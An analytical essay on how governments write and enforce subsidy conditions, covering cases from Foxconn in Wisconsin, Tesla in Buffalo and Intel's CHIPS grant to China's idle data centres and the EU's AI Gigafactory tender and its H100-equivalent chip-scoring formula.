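In November 2017 Wisconsin signed a 15-year contract with three companies belonging to Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer that assembles iPhones. The state offered up to $2.85 billion in tax credits for a $10 billion factory that would make large liquid-crystal displays and employ up to 13,000 people. If the credits exceeded the companies' tax bills, it would pay the difference in cash.

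The credits were worth 17% of wages and up to 15% of capital spending. To earn the job credits, Foxconn needed a minimum number of eligible employees on 31 December. The minimum was 260 in 2018 and 520 in 2019 (a quarter of the hiring the state expected that year), rising to 10,400 by 2027.

Foxconn had to report its figures by 1 April. It hired and paid an accounting firm to test them, and the Wisconsin Economic Development Corporation (WEDC), the state's development agency, then decided what to pay. The legislature's auditors checked WEDC's work every year. According to the Legislative Audit Bureau's *Electronics and Information Technology Manufacturing Zone Program* (2019), Foxconn reported 189 jobs for 2018 and WEDC accepted 113, so WEDC paid nothing. The accountants had skipped several checks that WEDC requested, including whether the employees worked in Wisconsin.

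The next year, WEDC approved the accountants' procedures in writing beforehand. The accountants tested 93 employees and found that 25 had used their badges to enter Foxconn buildings on fewer than five days in 2019, according to the Legislative Audit Bureau's report of the same name (2020). Foxconn still paid for the check, but WEDC now decided which tests the accountants ran.

The auditors also found mistakes in WEDC's rules. WEDC could have paid for all the wages of some people who had worked as little as five days in Wisconsin, while it excluded people from distant states who worked there. A condition that pays for jobs needs rules about where employees live, where they work and which company pays them. WEDC was still rewriting its rules two years into the contract.

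### Hiring in December

Foxconn reported 688 employees for 2019, and WEDC estimated that 281 were eligible. Urban Milwaukee's *Foxconn Squeezes Evers* cites a local reporter's finding that nearly 70% of 580 employees had started their jobs in the last quarter of the year, 246 of them in December. Josh Dzieza interviewed 19 employees for The Verge and reported that Foxconn had hired people it had no work for and laid off many of them after the deadline (republished in Chan and Selden 2020, *The 8th Wonder of the World*).

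The job credits gave Foxconn little reason to do this, since they depended on wages paid. The investment credits gave it more reason, because a clause quoted in *Foxconn Contract Has Huge Loophole* (Murphy, 2020) counted people hired partway through the year in full if they had full-time jobs at the end of it.

WEDC estimated that Foxconn had made $202.4 million of investments that might have qualified for a 15% credit, worth $30.4 million. Foxconn was 239 eligible employees short of the 520 it needed. Employing 239 more people for December at the minimum salary of $30,000 a year would have cost about $600,000 in wages, so each dollar of those wages could have brought in about $50 of investment credits.

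The state budget office thought another clause closed this loophole. In the Wisconsin Department of Administration's *Eligibility Determination for the Electronics and Information Technology Manufacturing Zone Credit Award* (2020), its staff pointed out that Foxconn had to maintain its jobs for 180 consecutive months, which ruled out hiring in December and cutting jobs afterwards. But relying on that clause would have left the state to argue in court about how the two clauses fitted together.

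An average is simpler, and hiring 239 people for December would raise a twelve-month average by only about 20. A Texas county used a longer average in October 2026, when it approved up to 35 years of tax breaks for a planned $10 billion Tesla solar factory (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's $10B solar factory could get 35 years of tax breaks*). InternetUA's *Округ у Техасі схвалив для Tesla до 35 років податкових пільг* (2026) reports that Tesla gets the longest term only if it averages at least 12,000 workers over two consecutive years. Tesla may choose any two years in the first decade, so the test doesn't guarantee that the jobs last, but a month of extra hiring would barely change the average.

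### The definition of the project

In October 2020 WEDC rejected the 2019 claim because none of Foxconn's jobs or investments were related to the project defined in the contract (WEDC 2020). That project was a "Generation 10.5" display factory, which processes sheets of glass about three metres wide. Foxconn had not started to build one and had told the state it had no plans to. The rejection did not depend on the number of employees, and WEDC didn't finish verifying the list.

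Foxconn disagreed, arguing that it had hired more than 520 full-time workers and invested $750 million (WUWM, 2020). If the contract had paid for any jobs at the site, the state would have had to dispute hundreds of them one by one. Under the contract's definition, the state could instead point out that the required factory had not been built. Foxconn was building a smaller plant, but a display-industry consultant advising the state estimated that it would have about 2.3% of the originally planned capacity.

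A definition this narrow can also punish a firm for a sensible change of plan. The price of television panels had fallen since 2017, and the consultant thought a huge new display factory no longer made commercial sense. From March 2019, WEDC responded by inviting Foxconn to apply for an amendment that matched what it was building. The definition's main effect was to force a renegotiation before any money was paid.

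The list of companies in the contract also protected the state, because only the three that signed had guaranteed to repay credits if the state demanded them back. By 2019 a fourth Foxconn company was running much of the work. If WEDC had accepted its claims, the state might have had no one to recover the money from.

### Roads that the state could not take back

Wisconsin paid no tax credits under the 2017 contract, but it and the local governments had already paid for land and infrastructure, and no clause about jobs could recover that money. Estimates of the amount differ. Urban Milwaukee's opinion column *The True Costs of New Foxconn Deal* counts $168 million of state spending on roads, $256 million of local spending and $257 million for power lines that electricity customers would pay for. Wisconsin Public Radio's *New Foxconn Deal Does Not Add Risk To State, Local Governments* puts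 local taxpayers' spending alone at over $1 billion, while Dzieza reported at least $400 million from state and local governments together.

The village of Mount Pleasant, where the site is, had protected itself better. The village's *Development Fact Sheet* lists a $60 million upfront payment from Foxconn and charges through which Foxconn repaid the cost of some of the land. Foxconn also guaranteed the tax revenue that $1.4 billion of new property would produce, whatever it built. The property was worth less than that, and Conquest-Ware (2026), in *Foxconn Paid Mount Pleasant $15 Million Make-Up Fee in 2025*, reports that Foxconn had paid nearly $30 million to cover two years' shortfall.

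This may be the best clause in the arrangement. It uses an assessed property value, so officials don't have to decide what counts as a job, and it requires Foxconn to make new payments rather than return money it has already received. But it covers only the village's and county's costs, and it can't restore the houses demolished for the site. Microsoft is now building a data centre campus on much of the land, so some of the roads and pipes may still be useful.

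### The 2021 contract

In April 2021 Wisconsin and Foxconn cut the maximum subsidy from $2.85 billion to $80 million, which Foxconn could earn by creating 1,454 jobs and investing $672 million. The new contract defined the project much more loosely, as locating and operating "a technology and manufacturing ecosystem" (quoted in Cushman 2021, *How much smaller is the new contract between Wisconsin and Foxconn*). That could describe almost any factory, but the state had less need of a strict definition with so much less money at stake.

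The contract also covered 2020, which had ended before Foxconn signed. WEDC verified 579 jobs against a minimum of 481 and awarded $28.8 million for that year, according to the Legislative Audit Bureau's January 2022 report on the programme. More than a third of the new maximum therefore rewarded hiring and construction that were already finished. That award is easier to defend as the price of getting out of the old contract than as an incentive.

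The checking had improved. When the accountants could not verify how many hours 69 employees had worked outside Wisconsin, WEDC excluded all of their wages, including $4.4 million for work inside the state. Foxconn lost nothing because its other wages already qualified it for the maximum, but it agreed to supply better records. By the end of 2024, Foxconn had created 1,242 jobs and earned $62.9 million, or about $51,000 a job, according to WEDC (2025). The agency then raised the maximum to $96 million and extended the contract to 2029.

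### Data labellers in a solar factory

New York did the opposite of Wisconsin. It paid more than $950 million to build and partly equip a factory for solar products in Buffalo, leased it out for a dollar a year, and relied on a $41.2 million penalty to enforce the promised jobs. Tesla took over the agreement from an earlier solar company. The state changed the job requirement several times, and PolitiFact's *Kolb takes aim Buffalo Billion job promises* notes that one amendment removed 1,440 jobs at local suppliers from it.

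| Deadline | Jobs required | Jobs reported |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 500 | 730, of which 400 were Panasonic's |
| May 2021, later extended | 1,460 in Buffalo | 1,058 |
| December 2021 | 1,460 in Buffalo | 1,619 full-time |
| December 2025 | 3,460 in the whole state | 3,459 full-time, plus a few part-time |

The first row comes from BTPM's *Tesla reports it has exceeded its employment goal at its Buffalo factory* (2019). Panasonic made solar cells at the same site, so counting its staff was at least consistent with the purpose. In 2021 Tesla closed the gap partly by hiring hundreds of people to work on self-driving cars, many of whom labelled the data used to train the software. The Buffalo News' *How Tesla built its Buffalo workforce beyond solar* reports that the agreement didn't specify the kind of job or the pay.

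The penalty helps to explain the hiring. In May 2021 Tesla was 402 jobs short, so the penalty would have been about $102,000 per missing job. Investigative Post's *Tesla reaches its jobs target* (2021) reports that the state moved the deadline to December. If a data labeller costs $45,000 a year in pay and benefits, hiring 402 of them for a year would have cost $18 million, less than half the penalty. That would have saved Tesla money even if they had done nothing useful, and Tesla did need the data.

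Tesla met the condition as the state had rewritten it, and the jobs were real and in a city that wanted them. The attempt to build a solar industry mostly failed, but the metric could not show this because the state had stopped measuring progress on solar. By late 2025 the count also included jobs outside Buffalo. WAMC's *Controversial Tesla factory in Buffalo finally meets job requirements* (2026) reports that 1,060 of the jobs were elsewhere in New York, including at dealerships. Tesla would have needed showrooms and mechanics to sell cars there anyway, so counting these jobs comes closer to gaming than counting the data labelling jobs did.

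Negotiations might have weakened the condition further. WAMC's *With Tesla contract under scrutiny NY legislators call to fine carmaker* (2025) describes a tentative deal to lower the statewide target to 3,000 jobs in return for rent and a supercomputer. Tesla's earlier, non-binding *Letter of intent* proposed that from 2030 the company should pay $3,333 for each missing job, and only if it fell below 85% of the target. It would owe nothing with 2,550 jobs and $1.5 million with 2,549. The original penalty was large enough to make Tesla hire almost anyone. Apart from the jump at 2,550 jobs, the proposed penalty would have been far too small to make it keep an employee who costs $45,000.

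### The price on an Indian phone invoice

Officials can count phones more easily than they can check prices. When India's electronics ministry examined the first claims under its 2020 phone scheme, it disputed some of the invoice values. The subsidy was a percentage of that value, so the price affected the payment even when the number of phones was not in doubt.

Because of the ₹15,000 minimum, a large manufacturer earned nothing in the first year on a phone invoiced at ₹14,900 and ₹906 on one invoiced at ₹15,100. If a factory sells to a company in its own group, the extra ₹200 is part of a transfer price and stays in the group. A brand that buys from an independent factory may also accept a higher invoice if the factory returns the difference as a discount on something else.

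Besides checking invoices against customs and tax declarations, the ministry could compare them with what unrelated distributors paid for the same model. Settling beforehand which of these prices counts, and whether to subtract discounts and returns, would keep honest firms from having to wait for their money while officials work out the rule.

### Paying early or late

A firm needs money most while it is building, when the government has received the least in return. Suppose the government promises $100 million for a motor factory that takes two years to build and must then run for five, with each year of production earning $20 million of the grant. The government's exposure is what it has paid minus the part of the grant the factory has earned.

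Under the milestone schedule, the government pays $30 million when the building is finished, $30 million when the machines are running, and $20 million after two years of production. It withholds the last $20 million until the fifth year is complete.

| Date | Exposure, paid in advance | Exposure, paid at milestones | Exposure, paid after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | $100 million | $0 | $0 |
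| Year 1, building finished | $100 million | $30 million | $0 |
| Year 2, machines running | $100 million | $60 million | $0 |
| Year 4, two years of production | $60 million | $40 million | $0 |
| Year 5, three years of production | $40 million | $20 million | $0 |
| Year 7, five years of production | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the firm goes bankrupt in year 2 and its creditors recover 20 cents on the dollar, the government loses $80 million under the first schedule, $48 million under the second and nothing under the third. If the government also built a $30 million road that only this factory needs, it loses another $30 million under all three. This is roughly what happened in Wisconsin, which paid tax credits on the third schedule but paid for roads on the first.

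Paying a grant later makes it less valuable to the firm. If the firm wants an 8% return, the three schedules are worth about $100 million, $80 million and $68 million at signing. To match the value of the first schedule by paying after delivery, the government would have to promise about $146 million.

Milestones are a reasonable compromise if each one is hard to reach without doing the real work. Foxconn built a factory building, but the state's consultant, who tracks orders for display-making equipment around the world, found none for this factory. In 2020 Foxconn got a permit to use the building for storage. Foxconn might have earned the first payment in the table but not the second.

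### Intel's grant becomes a shareholding

Under the US CHIPS Act, the Commerce Department paid firms as they reached agreed milestones in construction and production. It could demand the money back if a recipient substantially expanded chipmaking in China or another country of concern within ten years.

Firms that received more than $150 million also had to share some of their profits, up to 75% of the grant, if a project earned much more than they had forecast. This discouraged them from exaggerating how badly they needed help, because a firm that forecast low profits could ask for a larger grant but would be more likely to have to share its profits later.

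Intel, the American chipmaker, won up to $7.86 billion on these terms in November 2024 and had received $2.2 billion by August 2025. The government then agreed to exchange the remaining $5.7 billion, and $3.2 billion from a separate programme for military chips, for 433 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, a stake of just under 10%. Intel announced that the clawback and profit-sharing terms on the first $2.2 billion would end.

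The amended agreement also dropped the project milestones, so Intel received the $5.7 billion sooner. Intel had to show that it had already spent at least $7.87 billion on eligible projects. The restrictions on share buybacks and on expansion in countries of concern remained.

This may turn out to be a better investment for taxpayers than a grant, because the shares have no 75% cap on gains. But it removed the pressure on Intel to build particular factories. While $5.7 billion was unpaid, the government could have responded to a cancelled plant by keeping the money. Now, as a shareholder, it might profit from a cancellation. If investors welcomed the savings and the share price rose 10%, its $8.9 billion stake would gain about $890 million. The government also received the right to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if the company gave up majority control of its chipmaking business, but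 this covers only one of the ways the original plan could fail.

### Why governments seldom take money back

WEDC paid Foxconn nothing under the 2017 contract, but it had much more trouble recovering money already paid to other recipients. Milwaukee Independent reports that an audit of 68 awards that had ended by mid-2018 found that recipients had created 2,084 of the 5,970 jobs they owed. WEDC had awarded $462,000 in job-creation credits to a recipient that lost 17 jobs. The Associated Press (2019) wrote that the agency had struggled to recover loans since its creation in 2011, and Wisconsin Public Radio's *Audit Says WEDC Didn't Meet Job Creation Goals* (2023) reported that it was still slow to do so.

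Bankruptcy is one reason governments fail to recover subsidies. The firms that miss their targets are often those in the worst financial trouble, so a government may win its case and find no money left. A guarantee from a parent company helps, as does a legal claim on the firm's machines.

Successful firms also get political protection. In early 2026 New York was still deciding whether to collect the $41.2 million from Tesla. Hope Knight, head of the state's development agency, said that the factory was supporting 2,000 families and that nobody had proposed an alternative use. A minister who announced a factory also has a reason not to declare it a failure, and extending the deadline is less embarrassing than demanding repayment.

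Sunk costs also weaken the government's position. New York could evict Tesla, but it would be left with a very large building designed for another company. John Kaehny, the head of a watchdog group, wanted the state to ask other companies whether they would lease the factory. Even if none moved in, serious interest from one would make the threat to evict Tesla more believable.

### Raising the chance of detection

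Random audits can check a whole claim cheaply if officials apply the sample's failure rate to all of it. The accountants who tested 93 of Foxconn's 688 reported employees found badge problems with 25 of them, or 27%. If WEDC had rejected only those 25, a false entry outside the sample would have cost Foxconn nothing. A contract can instead let the agency reduce the whole claim by the share that fails. With a sample of 93, that share could be off by about nine percentage points either way, so a fair rule might deduct 18%, the low end of the range, and let the firm pay for a larger sample if it objects.

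Outside records are useful when the people who keep them gain nothing from the subsidy. Payroll tax returns, electricity bills and machine suppliers' order books meet that test better than a firm's own spreadsheet. Badge records belong to the firm, but they are hard to fake for hundreds of people over a year. China's mileage rule for electric vehicles similarly used data from the vehicle in place of a licence.

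Withholding the last payment shifts the burden of proof to the firm in any dispute over the money. The withheld sum should be larger than what the firm would save by stopping early. In the table, the factory will run for a fifth year only if its losses that year are less than $20 million.

Whistleblower rewards suit frauds that many employees can see. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the federal government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered, and the wrongdoer can owe three times the loss. If the pump factory faced triple damages for its bolted motors, honest production would become more profitable than cheating at an 18% chance of detection instead of 27.5%, and the reward would also make detection more likely. However, governments and firms also have to deal with weak accusations.

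Rewarding whistleblowers can't make up for a loose definition, however. Dozens of people in Foxconn's offices knew they had little to do, but under a contract that counted anyone in a full-time job on 31 December, a whistleblower among them might have had no false statement to report.

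## Subsidising and buying AI computing capacity

Officials can count the AI accelerators in a data centre more easily than the useful jobs in a factory, but the count does not show whether anyone uses the accelerators. China supported AI data centres largely by helping companies to build them, and many of the centres stood mostly idle. The European Union is trying to avoid this by buying computing time from data centres that private companies build. Its rules depend instead on how officials convert different chips into one unit, the H100-equivalent.

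### Idle data centres in China

Chinese local governments attracted AI data centres with cheap land, electricity and loans. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press reports that up to 80% of the newly built computing capacity was unused. In July 2025, Reuters reported that utilisation, the share of available time during which the chips are working, was 20% to 30%. AI use has grown for another year since then, so these figures may overstate how much capacity is idle now.

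A low figure does not prove that developers gamed the subsidies. Suppose a data centre costs 100 million yuan to build and 5 million yuan a year to run, and lasts five years. It would earn 40 million yuan a year if customers rented all its capacity.

| Utilisation | Operating profit over five years | Result without subsidy | Result with 30 million yuan of support | Result with 80 million yuan of support |
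|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 175 million | +75 million | +105 million | +155 million |
| 25% | 25 million | −75 million | −45 million | +5 million |

A developer that received 30 million yuan and ended up at 25% utilisation lost money, so it probably misjudged the market. With 80 million yuan of support, it could have expected the building to sit idle and still made a profit. To distinguish these cases, officials have to add up everything the developer received, including cheap land and electricity from other offices.

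There is evidence of both gaming and poor planning. MIT Technology Review reported that some developers used data centre projects to obtain subsidised power, land or loans, and that some sold the power back to the grid. Other developers planned poorly, putting data centres in remote provinces with cheap electricity, too far from the big cities to run services that must respond to users quickly.

Demand also changed after construction began, as many smaller companies stopped training their own models. The monthly rent for a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips fell from a peak of about 180,000 yuan to 75,000, a price at which even a careful developer could have lost money.

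The government's push for Chinese chips may have lowered utilisation further. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign ones. Much AI software is written for Nvidia's chips, and adapting it to others takes engineers' time, so some customers would prefer to rent elsewhere. But an order for domestic chips gives their makers revenue and experience even if half the data centre's capacity is unused. As with China's solar panels, a ministry has to decide whether it is supporting the equipment makers or the users before it can judge whether low utilisation is a failure.

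### Paying the customers

Several Chinese cities also subsidise users through computing vouchers. Shanghai's vouchers cover up to 30% of the cost of renting computing power. Customers still pay at least 70% of the bill, so they have a reason to rent only what they need. A data centre without customers earns nothing from the scheme.

A voucher is still open to fraud if the customer and the provider cooperate. Suppose they sign a rental contract for 10 million yuan, the customer pays, and the provider secretly returns the money. The city contributes 3 million yuan for computing that never took place. They could also inflate the price of a real rental. If they raise the bill from 10 million to 12 million yuan and the provider refunds the extra 2 million, the voucher grows by 600,000 yuan.

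The city can make both schemes harder by refusing to pay for rentals between related companies and by comparing the bill with the provider's job records and electricity use. It can also set a maximum subsidy per H100-equivalent hour, so a higher bill no longer brings a larger voucher. Even with these rules, the city could still pay for computing that customers would have rented anyway.

### Europe's AI Gigafactories

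In July 2026 the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, invited companies to build "AI Gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running AI models. Under its *Tender Specifications* (2026), consortia compete in two categories, called lots.

| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned number of projects | 4 | 3 |
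| Minimum capacity, first phase | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Maximum EU payment, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Minimum capacity after expansion | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| Maximum further EU payment for expansion | €400 million | €800 million |

National governments must at least match the EU's payment. The EU has committed money only for the first phase, and the expansion depends on its budget from 2028. In both phases, the EU's payment cannot exceed 17% of the project's IT investment.

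The consortium builds the data centre with its own money and has up to 18 months after signing to get it ready. Once a technical audit confirms that the first chips are installed and ready to operate, the public buyers pay at regular intervals for five years in return for a guaranteed share of the computing time. This is an off-take contract, a promise to buy a set amount of future output and pay for it as it is delivered.

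If the consortium goes bankrupt during construction, the public buyers will therefore have paid nothing for computing. Public bodies may still lose any land, equipment or infrastructure they have contributed. Bidders must declare these contributions. Wisconsin took the same risk with its roads for Foxconn.

Five yearly payments of €20 million are worth about €80 million when the data centre opens, and about €71 million at signing, to a consortium that wants an 8% return. In answers published before the call, EuroHPC JU planned to let bidders choose between an upfront contribution and payments over time, with the payments increased to compensate for the delay. The final call offers only payments over time and applies the 17% limit to them without any increase.

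Public purchases of computing time cover only a small part of the data centre's capacity. If the EU and national governments spent the full €200 million on a Lot 1 project at €2 per H100-equivalent hour, they would buy 100 million hours over five years. That equals the output of about 2,280 H100-equivalents running continuously, or 9% of the required 25,000. The consortium has to find customers for the other 91%, and it bears most of the loss if it cannot.

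The public share can also go unused, because governments have promised to buy their hours before they know how many researchers and small companies will want them. A policy brief by interface, a European think tank, found that start-ups applying AI did not see access to gigafactories as a priority. If nobody uses the hours, the government has wasted its money even though the consortium has kept its promise. Governments can reduce this risk by reserving fewer hours at first, or by letting other users take hours that nobody has booked.

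EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) set a deadline of 12 November 2026, with winners expected in early 2027. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), the Lot 2 deadline later moved to 3 December, which has now passed. On 5 November EuroHPC JU moved the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027 so that national governments could finish their budget procedures. Bidders who had already submitted tenders had to resubmit them, but the conditions stayed the same.

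### When a larger bill brings more public money

In the first phase, the EU pays the fixed ceiling for the lot or 17% of IT investment, whichever is lower. The two amounts are equal when investment is about €588 million in Lot 1 (€100 million ÷ 0.17) and about €1.18 billion in Lot 2. A consortium can receive more by declaring a higher investment, but only up to that threshold.

The table shows what a Lot 1 bidder would gain by overstating its investment by €50 million, if national governments match the EU exactly.

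| Real IT investment | EU limit on honest figures | EU limit after adding €50 million | Extra public purchases, EU and national |
|---|---|---|---|
| €350 million | €59.5 million | €68 million | €17 million |
| €500 million | €85 million | €93.5 million | €17 million |
| €570 million | €96.9 million | €100 million | €6.2 million |
| €600 million | €100 million | €100 million | €0 |

A bid well below €588 million is plausible, because each new chip counts as several H100s. A bidder could reach 25,000 H100-equivalents with about 5,500 of the accelerators in Nvidia's GB300 rack system. If each cost €60,000, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, the investment would be about €330 million and the EU could pay at most €56 million. EuroHPC JU expects a whole project to cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, but that figure includes buildings, operation and later expansion,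 which do not count toward the first-phase limit.

The public buyers receive more computing time for the extra €17 million in the table, at the price in the bid. If the consortium could have sold those hours to other customers at the same price, it gains nothing by overstating its costs. If the chips would have been idle and running them costs a quarter of the price, it gains about €12.8 million. Under China's Golden Sun programme, by contrast, an inflated invoice brought more money with no extra output. The off-take contract removes much of the incentive to inflate costs, but a consortium that struggles to find customers still gains by doing so.

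The consortium also has ways to overstate its IT investment. This category covers accelerators, storage, networking, racks, dedicated cooling, rack-level power equipment and the software needed to offer AI services, but not the building or general utilities. The consortium could buy software licences from one of its members at an inflated price, or classify general cooling equipment as dedicated to the computers. Moving €30 million of cooling into the eligible category would raise the public limit by €10.2 million without changing the data centre.

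Independent financial experts will compare the bidder's costs with those of similar projects, which should catch large exaggerations. An audit of the purchase invoices, including transfer prices, would be a stronger check. Fixing the maximum payment per H100-equivalent would remove the incentive to inflate the cost, but it would make the definition of an H100-equivalent matter even more.

### Who controls the data centre and who uses it

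The call is partly meant to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology companies, so each consortium must have a coordinator that Europeans control. This is much stricter than requiring 51% European ownership. EuroHPC JU defines control as the ability to exercise decisive influence, directly or through other companies, in law or in practice. Control can come from majority ownership, special voting rights, the composition of the board, or commercial and financial ties. Officials must also consider whether several foreign owners together control the coordinator.

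Suppose a European company owns 60% of the coordinator, and an American cloud company owns 40% and can veto its annual budget. The coordinator passes a majority-ownership test, but the veto may give the American company control. The broader definition, based on decisive influence, is harder to game by rearranging shares, but it is also harder for honest bidders to apply because they can't calculate decisive influence from a share register.

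The test applies only to the coordinator. Other consortium members can come from any country on a long list that includes the United States. In a letter sent before the call, the German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) asked EuroHPC JU to reject consortia in which non-European cloud companies held a dominant or controlling position. The final rules do require the coordinator to lead the project rather than serve as an administrative front.

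The rules are much looser for the data centre's largest customers. Consortia can sign "anchor customers", including large American cloud companies, whose long contracts help pay for construction. These customers can run their own share of the computing capacity, and the services they sell from it may be exempt from the call's general sovereignty conditions. They must still accept screening of their users, and the consortium must protect the underlying data centre from unauthorised access.

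A Lot 1 project could therefore lease 15,000 of its 25,000 H100-equivalents to an American cloud company, sell 2,280 to governments, and still have a European coordinator. The project would increase computing capacity in Europe but leave most of the business with a company on which Europe already depends. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that the companies with enough demand to make these projects viable will probably include those whose dominance the EU wants to reduce.

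The exemption is practical because, if European customers do not yet need 25,000 H100-equivalents, an American tenant can pay for machines that would otherwise be idle, as many in China were. Bidders must also present a plan with a timetable for serving more European users. But the call sets no minimum European share of the computing time, and the plan is only part of a "business model and market strategy" criterion worth at most five of the 100 points in the final ranking.

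The exemption is also in some tension with the definition of control, because commercial ties can be a source of control and a customer that rents most of a data centre can threaten to leave. Officials may eventually have to decide whether a tenant has become so important that the European coordinator no longer controls the project. A published limit on any one customer's share of capacity would settle this in advance, but it might make the project harder to finance.

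### Calculating an H100-equivalent

To prevent a consortium from meeting the call's minimum sizes with the same number of weaker chips, EuroHPC JU gives each type of accelerator an index score, with the Nvidia H100 set at 1.00, and multiplies the number of chips by the score. The score comes from published or declared specifications, using a formula in Annex 6 of the call.

AI chips can store each number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, a choice called the precision. Lower precision is faster but less exact. At each precision, the formula estimates a chip's speed P from how fast it can calculate and how fast it can receive data from its memory.

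P = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ (I × BW ÷ f) + 1 ÷ C)

C is the number of operations per second the chip can perform at that precision. BW is the memory bandwidth, the amount of data that moves between the chip and its main memory each second. I is the number of operations that one byte of data supports, which EuroHPC JU fixes at 0.125 for 32-bit numbers, 0.25 for 16-bit, 0.5 for 8-bit and 1 for 4-bit. The factor f is fixed at 0.001.

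The first fraction inside the brackets is the time taken to fetch the data for one operation, and the second is the time taken to perform it. The formula adds them and converts the total back into a speed. If the two times are equal, P is half of C.

The formula divides a chip's memory bandwidth by the factor f, which is 0.001, and so multiplies the bandwidth by 1,000. EuroHPC JU's explanation would suggest multiplying by 0.001 instead, because it says that only about 0.1% of the bandwidth contributes to sustained performance. Dividing makes sense if the chip reuses each piece of data many times after fetching it, and only dividing produces the official score for the H100.

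The final step is to multiply each P by a weight and add the results. The weights are 0.05 for the 32-bit speed and, for each pair of formats combined, 0.35 for 16-bit, 0.375 for 8-bit and 0.225 for 4-bit.

Nvidia's specifications for the H100 give a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. Its speeds, in trillions of operations per second, are 67 at 32-bit, 989.5 at 16-bit and 1,979 at 8-bit. It has no 4-bit arithmetic, so the formula counts its 4-bit speed as zero. At 16-bit, the memory limit is 0.25 × 3.35 ÷ 0.001 = 837.5 trillion operations per second, so

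P = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ 837.5 + 1 ÷ 989.5) = 453.6.

The other precisions work in the same way.

| Precision | Memory limit | Calculation speed C | Estimated speed P | Weight | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 418.75 | 67 | 57.8 | 0.05 | 2.9 |
| 16-bit | 837.5 | 989.5 | 453.6 | 0.35 | 158.8 |
| 8-bit | 1,675 | 1,979 | 907.2 | 0.375 | 340.2 |
| 4-bit | 3,350 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | 501.8 |

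EuroHPC JU's official total is 501.08. The difference is less than 0.2%, which rounding in the published specifications could explain.

The formula is supposed to use speeds that a chip can sustain, but the H100's official score almost exactly matches one calculated from Nvidia's maximum speeds. If a rival chip had the same maximum speeds, and its maker honestly reported that it sustains 80% of them in both calculation and memory bandwidth, the chip would score 0.80, although an H100 might slow down just as much in real use.

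A chip maker could also overstate a chip's speeds. Nvidia's datasheet gives the H100's 16-bit and 8-bit speeds as 1,979 and 3,958, with a note that they assume "sparsity", a technique that skips some calculations when many of the numbers are zero. These figures are double the speeds without sparsity, and entering them for an otherwise identical chip would raise its score from 1.00 to 1.30. Bidders have to supply the chip maker's official data for any chip EuroHPC JU has not already scored, and the evaluators have to check whether those speeds assume sparsity.

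### A chip with faster 4-bit arithmetic

Suppose a new chip is identical to the H100 except that it can also calculate in both 4-bit formats, at 3,958 trillion operations per second, twice its 8-bit speed. Its estimated 4-bit speed is

P = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ 3,350 + 1 ÷ 3,958) = 1,814.

With a weight of 0.225, this adds 408 points and brings the total to about 910. The chip scores 1.8, so a consortium needs only about 41,300 of them to reach 75,000 H100-equivalents. If the chip supports just one of the two 4-bit formats, it scores 1.4 and the consortium needs about 53,200.

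The effect is so large because the formula multiplies each weight by a raw speed. A chip performs many more operations per second at 4-bit than at 16-bit, so the 4-bit formats supply 45% of the new chip's score despite a weight of 22.5%. To stop higher raw speeds from giving low-precision formats extra influence, EuroHPC JU could first divide each speed by a reference speed at the same precision. That would require a reference chip with 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 lacks.

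The extra speed is useful mainly for running finished models. Developers often compress a trained model's weights to 4 bits, since small rounding errors usually do little harm to its answers. Training adjusts the weights in many tiny steps, which rounding can erase, so developers do most training in 16-bit or 8-bit formats. Chip makers are working on 4-bit training.

A consortium could meet the 75,000 minimum with 41,300 of the new chips, but it would have only 55% as much 16-bit computing power as one with 75,000 H100s. If the EU wants to help European companies train very large models, the first consortium would help much less. It would be gaming the minimum if it chose the chips for their score, but not if it chose them because its customers mainly want to run models.

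The emphasis on low precision is reasonable for many of the intended users. EuroHPC JU plans to spend 40% to 50% of the first contracts' computing time on ready-to-use AI services for public agencies and small companies, which mostly means running models. The specifications also describe the score as a benchmark "relevant to large-scale AI training", but the formula doesn't measure the amount of memory on each chip or the connections between chips, which matter a great deal when thousands of them train one model together.

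Bidders must also report how fast their systems train and run standard AI models, but those results are worth only three of the 100 points in the final ranking. A separate minimum for 16-bit computing power would do more to ensure that the systems can train models well, though it would add one more number to check.

Bidders can also raise the score of a chip that lacks built-in 4-bit arithmetic. They can claim an "effective" speed for a precision that the chip only imitates through software, as long as they justify the method. A chip otherwise identical to the H100 that handled 4-bit numbers at its ordinary 8-bit speed would score 1.56. The H100's score is fixed at 1.00, so two chips with the same abilities could receive different scores because the maker of one submitted a justification.

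### Chips with preset scores

EuroHPC JU has already scored the chips bidders are most likely to use, which limits disputes about those formats and footnotes. The scores vary widely.

| Accelerator | Official score | Chips needed for 25,000 | Chips needed for 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| AMD MI355X | 2.32 | 10,776 | 32,328 |
| Google TPU v7 | 3.34 | 7,486 | 22,456 |
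| Nvidia GB300 rack system | 4.55 | 5,495 | 16,484 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin rack system | 7.26 | 3,444 | 10,331 |

A government announcement of 75,000 H100-equivalents may describe a data centre with about 10,000 newer chips. EuroHPC JU set the minimum at roughly three times the capacity of JUPITER, a German supercomputer that it estimates at 24,000 H100-equivalents. Because new chips improve while the H100 stays the same, a fixed minimum becomes easier to reach each year, and 75,000 will be a less ambitious requirement by the time the expansion begins.

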